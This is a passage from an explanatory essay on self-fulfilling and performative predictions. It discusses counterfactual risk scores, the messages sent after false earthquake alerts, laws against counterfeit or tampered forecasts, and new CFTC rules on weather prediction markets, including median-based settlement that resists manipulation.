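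Even a complete record of forecasts and outcomes can reveal only repeated distortion. If an issuer publishes 20% whenever its forecasters believe 10%, readers would expect about 13 events over 64 such forecasts and see about 6, a gap roughly large enough that bad luck is no longer a good explanation. An official who shades a single forecast before an evacuation leaves no such pattern. The record also cannot show whether a forecast caused the outcome it predicted.

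### Testing what a prediction does to people

Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025), in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, argue that performative systems, whose predictions change their own outcomes, place new responsibilities on developers, the organisations that use them, regulators and policy-makers. They write that researchers on algorithmic fairness have studied bias and discrimination closely but have paid little attention to such predictions. Their paper is mainly a call to take up the problem, so what each group should have to do is still open.

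Zezulka and Genin, in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, are more specific about what developers should predict. One of their examples comes from a study of pneumonia patients in Pittsburgh. A model learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia, which surprised the researchers. Asthmatics had done well because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. If doctors had used the model to send low-risk patients home, asthmatics would have lost the treatment that made them low-risk.

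Suppose 5% of asthmatics die with intensive care and 20% die at home. The model was trained only on treated patients, so it predicts 5%. A hospital that admits everyone with a risk above 10% would send asthmatics home, where 20% of them would die. The model would have looked accurate in every check against past records. A better model would give the doctor two figures to compare for each patient, which for asthmatics would be 5% if admitted and 20% if not.

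Zezulka and Genin call these counterfactual predictions and prefer them to the two usual remedies. One remedy is to look for predictions that come true after publication, but as the bank example showed, such a prediction can cause the disaster it predicts. The other is to choose the prediction with the best consequences, which is steering for a good purpose. They object that this makes the prediction useless as evidence for anyone who doesn't share the purpose. If an employment office raises the risk scores of people it wants caseworkers to help, a caseworker can't tell whether a high score means that someone will struggle to find work or that the office thinks the person deserves a training place.

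A dispute over job training illustrates the point. Some officials want to reserve places for people at moderate risk of long-term unemployment because they think the highest-risk people will not benefit. Others want to help the highest-risk people first. A standard risk score can't settle this because it doesn't predict what training would achieve. Zezulka and Genin found in Swiss data that high-risk workers had been less likely to get the most effective courses, although they stood to gain the most. Giving them priority narrowed the gap between men and women without raising overall long-term unemployment, so the officials had less reason to disagree than they thought.

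The main difficulty is that counterfactual predictions need evidence about decisions that nobody took. If hospitals have almost never sent asthmatics home, their records contain little about how asthmatics do there, and a trial would be unethical. The forecaster must then rely on judgement about what the untaken option would lead to, and, as in the Covid example, could exaggerate its effects with little risk of being caught.

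Randomised trials like those recommended for hospital models are the best way to test a system after it comes into use, where they are ethical. If 70% of pupils would graduate without a dropout warning, a trial needs about 1,400 pupils with a score and 1,400 without one to have a good chance of detecting a gain of 4.8 points, the size estimated in Wisconsin. Detecting a gain of two points takes about 8,000 in each group. A state education department can run a trial that large, but a single hospital testing one new risk score often can't, so several would have to pool their results, which a regulator could require. Public flood warnings are even harder to test this way, because nobody can withhold a warning from half of a town.

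### What people want to hear after a false alarm

In May 2020, ShakeAlert sent a false earthquake alert to residents of Ridgecrest, California, ten months after a series of strong earthquakes there. Nevada's false alert was therefore not the system's first, although Angie Lux had suggested it was. Robert de Groot made a narrower claim to KQED, that the Nevada alert was the first complete false alert to come from a problem in the field.

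A follow-up message told Ridgecrest residents that ShakeAlert had cancelled the alert, that the event required investigation, and "if you protected yourself, well done". For *Public perceptions of U.S. earthquake early warning post-alert messages*, Sutton, Wood and colleagues (2023) interviewed 40 residents about the message, then showed alternatives to focus groups in Southern California. People found the mention of an investigation confusing and mostly disliked the praise. They wanted to know whether they were safe. Nolan (2023) reports in *CEHC Professor Examines Earthquake Post-Alert Messaging Following False Alarm* that many residents kept sheltering for a long time, even after the message arrived.

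An issuer correcting a false alert can't promise there won't be an earthquake, as one participant pointed out, but others would have preferred phrases such as "no further action is required". An honest message can satisfy both by saying that the alert was wrong, there was no earthquake, and nobody needs to stay under cover because of the alert. It doesn't have to promise anything about future earthquakes. Sutton recommends putting safety first and the organisation's reputation and public education second, so an issuer that wants to mention its investigation can do so at the end.

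An earlier survey seems to conflict with this finding. *Great expectations for earthquake early warnings on the United States West Coast* (Bostrom, McBride and colleagues, 2022) reports the responses of about 3,300 adults in California, Oregon and Washington in February 2021. Most were tolerant of mistaken warnings but wanted a quick explanation. The two findings are consistent if people want to know why an error happened rather than hear that someone is investigating it. The survey was large and representative but asked about hypothetical errors, whereas the interviews covered one real error in one town where people were nervous.

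ShakeAlert's message after the Nevada alert was better in one respect, because it stated plainly that there had been no earthquake. But it also said that staff were "currently looking into why the alerts were issued" (Phan, 2025, *USGS confirms false 5.9 quake reported in Nevada*), repeating the part that Ridgecrest residents had found unhelpful.

How quickly an issuer can retract a false alert depends mostly on preparation. Hawaii's officials lost half an hour because they had no template for a retraction, so the easiest improvement is to write one in advance and send it through the same channel as the alert. Cancellations need as much protection as warnings, because a forged one during a real emergency could bring people out of shelter while they are still in danger. People might also check a cancellation less carefully because it is welcome news. None of these studies tested how people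 react when an issuer announces deliberate tampering.

### Laws against false forecasts and alerts

The European Union's AI Act does not specifically regulate weather forecasting. Mahendran and colleagues explain that issuing weather warnings is a matter for sovereign states. The Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which it identifies by use rather than technology. A model that scores loan applicants is therefore high-risk, but a forecasting model may not be, even if its forecast could lead a city to evacuate.

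Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly and override it. Article 15 covers accuracy and security, and requires measures against corrupted training data, tampered components and inputs designed to make the model fail, so it would cover adversarial observations. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, in most cases until December 2027.

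Mahendran and colleagues suggest that weather services adopt these duties through voluntary codes of conduct, which the Act itself encourages. This would take little extra work, since careful centres already do much of what the duties require, but a code binds only those who sign it. The two articles also barely cover performative effects. Article 15 requires developers of systems that keep learning to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs become later inputs. That requirement probably wouldn't be enough to catch the hospital score that became more accurate as patients died, because its error lay in the treatment decisions it prompted.

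In the United States, section 2074 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime, punishable by up to 90 days in prison, to knowingly publish a counterfeit weather forecast or warning presented as coming from the government's weather service. The law would apply to someone who forges a hurricane warning, but not to someone who feeds false data into a genuine forecast or to an official who slants one. It also covers only weather. The Colorado ranchers went to prison for fraud involving rain gauges, not forecasts.

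The Federal Communications Commission forbids anyone to transmit the national alert system's codes or attention signal outside a real emergency or an authorised test. In 2018, after Hawaii's false missile alert, it also required broadcasters to notify it within 24 hours of discovering that they had sent out a false alert. That duty applies to the stations that relay an alert, not the agency that wrote it, although in Hawaii the agency made the mistake. It also requires them to tell only the commission, when the public more urgently needs to know.

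French law may reach further than American law on counterfeit forecasts, because it covers the data as well as the forecast. Météo-France confirmed to DL News that its complaint about the Paris thermometer alleged "tampering with an automated data processing system". The French penal code punishes distorting the operation of such a system with up to five years in prison and a fine of €150,000. But legislators wrote the offence with hackers in mind. If somebody warmed the air beside the sensor, the instrument measured that air correctly, and a defence lawyer could argue that nobody had tampered with the system. No court appears to have ruled on the point.

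All these laws deal with forgery, tampering or misuse of an alert signal. None deals with an issuer that picks the forecast it prefers from several that would each come true if published. A law against this would be hard to write, because a health agency that publishes an alarming forecast to prevent an outbreak is also choosing its forecast for the effect it will have.

### New rules for prediction markets

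The rules on prediction markets have changed fastest, because bets give people a direct reason to falsify a measurement. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* notes that regulated American exchanges developed contracts on temperature, rain and wind in the 1990s. An energy company can use one to insure itself against a warm winter, and anybody with a phone can now take the other side.

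On 4 December 2026 the CFTC approved a final rule on which contracts are against the public interest, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026). The rule does little to prevent tampering with thermometers because it covers contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or illegal conduct, not weather, as KPMG's *Prediction Markets CFTC Proposal on Public Interest Determinations* (2026) explains. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CFTC Issues Prediction Market Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Public Interest Determinations* (2026) stresses that exchanges must still meet an older requirement to make sure their contracts are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". KPMG expects that later rules may clarify what this means.

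For now, the exchanges mostly police themselves. *CFTC proposes rule framework for prediction markets* (Traders Union) reports that the CFTC told them in March 2026 that they are the front-line regulators, and that Kalshi has begun to verify where traders in sensitive markets work. That check could stop a weather service employee from betting on the service's own readings. But exchanges earn more when people trade more, so they have a reason to keep popular contracts open. Shaw (2026), in *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets*, accuses the commission of giving up powers it has. In its June proposal, the CFTC defends judging contracts one by one, arguing that a ban on whole subjects would also remove useful contracts.

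A second rule, which the CFTC announced on 23 November (Crowdfund Insider, *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts*, 2026), should help investigators. From 29 January 2027, exchanges must collect data on traders' identities and report event contracts much as they report futures (Tupikova, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, 2026). In Paris the trader deleted the account within days, so a record of who owned it would have mattered. The rule applies only to exchanges that the CFTC regulates.

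In July 2026, France ordered Polymarket completely blocked, with fines of €100,000 for people who share the site's odds, according to Lellouche. Boursorama's *Paris sur la météo, les guerres, la politique* (2026) reported that Polymarket was contesting the ban by late August. Blocking a site in one country removes some of the money at stake, but people elsewhere can still bet on French temperature readings.

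Better contracts would remove more of the temptation to manipulate. PTG (2026), a traders' group, asked the CFTC to begin with contracts that resist manipulation and settle on objective, verifiable data. The Paris reading was objective and verifiable, but it was still easy to distort because the bet relied on one instrument. Suppose a bet instead used the median, or middle value, of the highs at three airports, 18.6, 18.8 and 18.9 °C. If someone pushed the 18.8 up to 21.9, the median would rise only to 18.9, while the average would rise by about 1 °C.

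The median would also have stopped the simplest form of the Colorado fraud. In the earlier example, covering one of the four gauges would have left the median unchanged, so the conspirators would have had to cover at least two gauges in every square. But a median also ignores a real drought at a single gauge.
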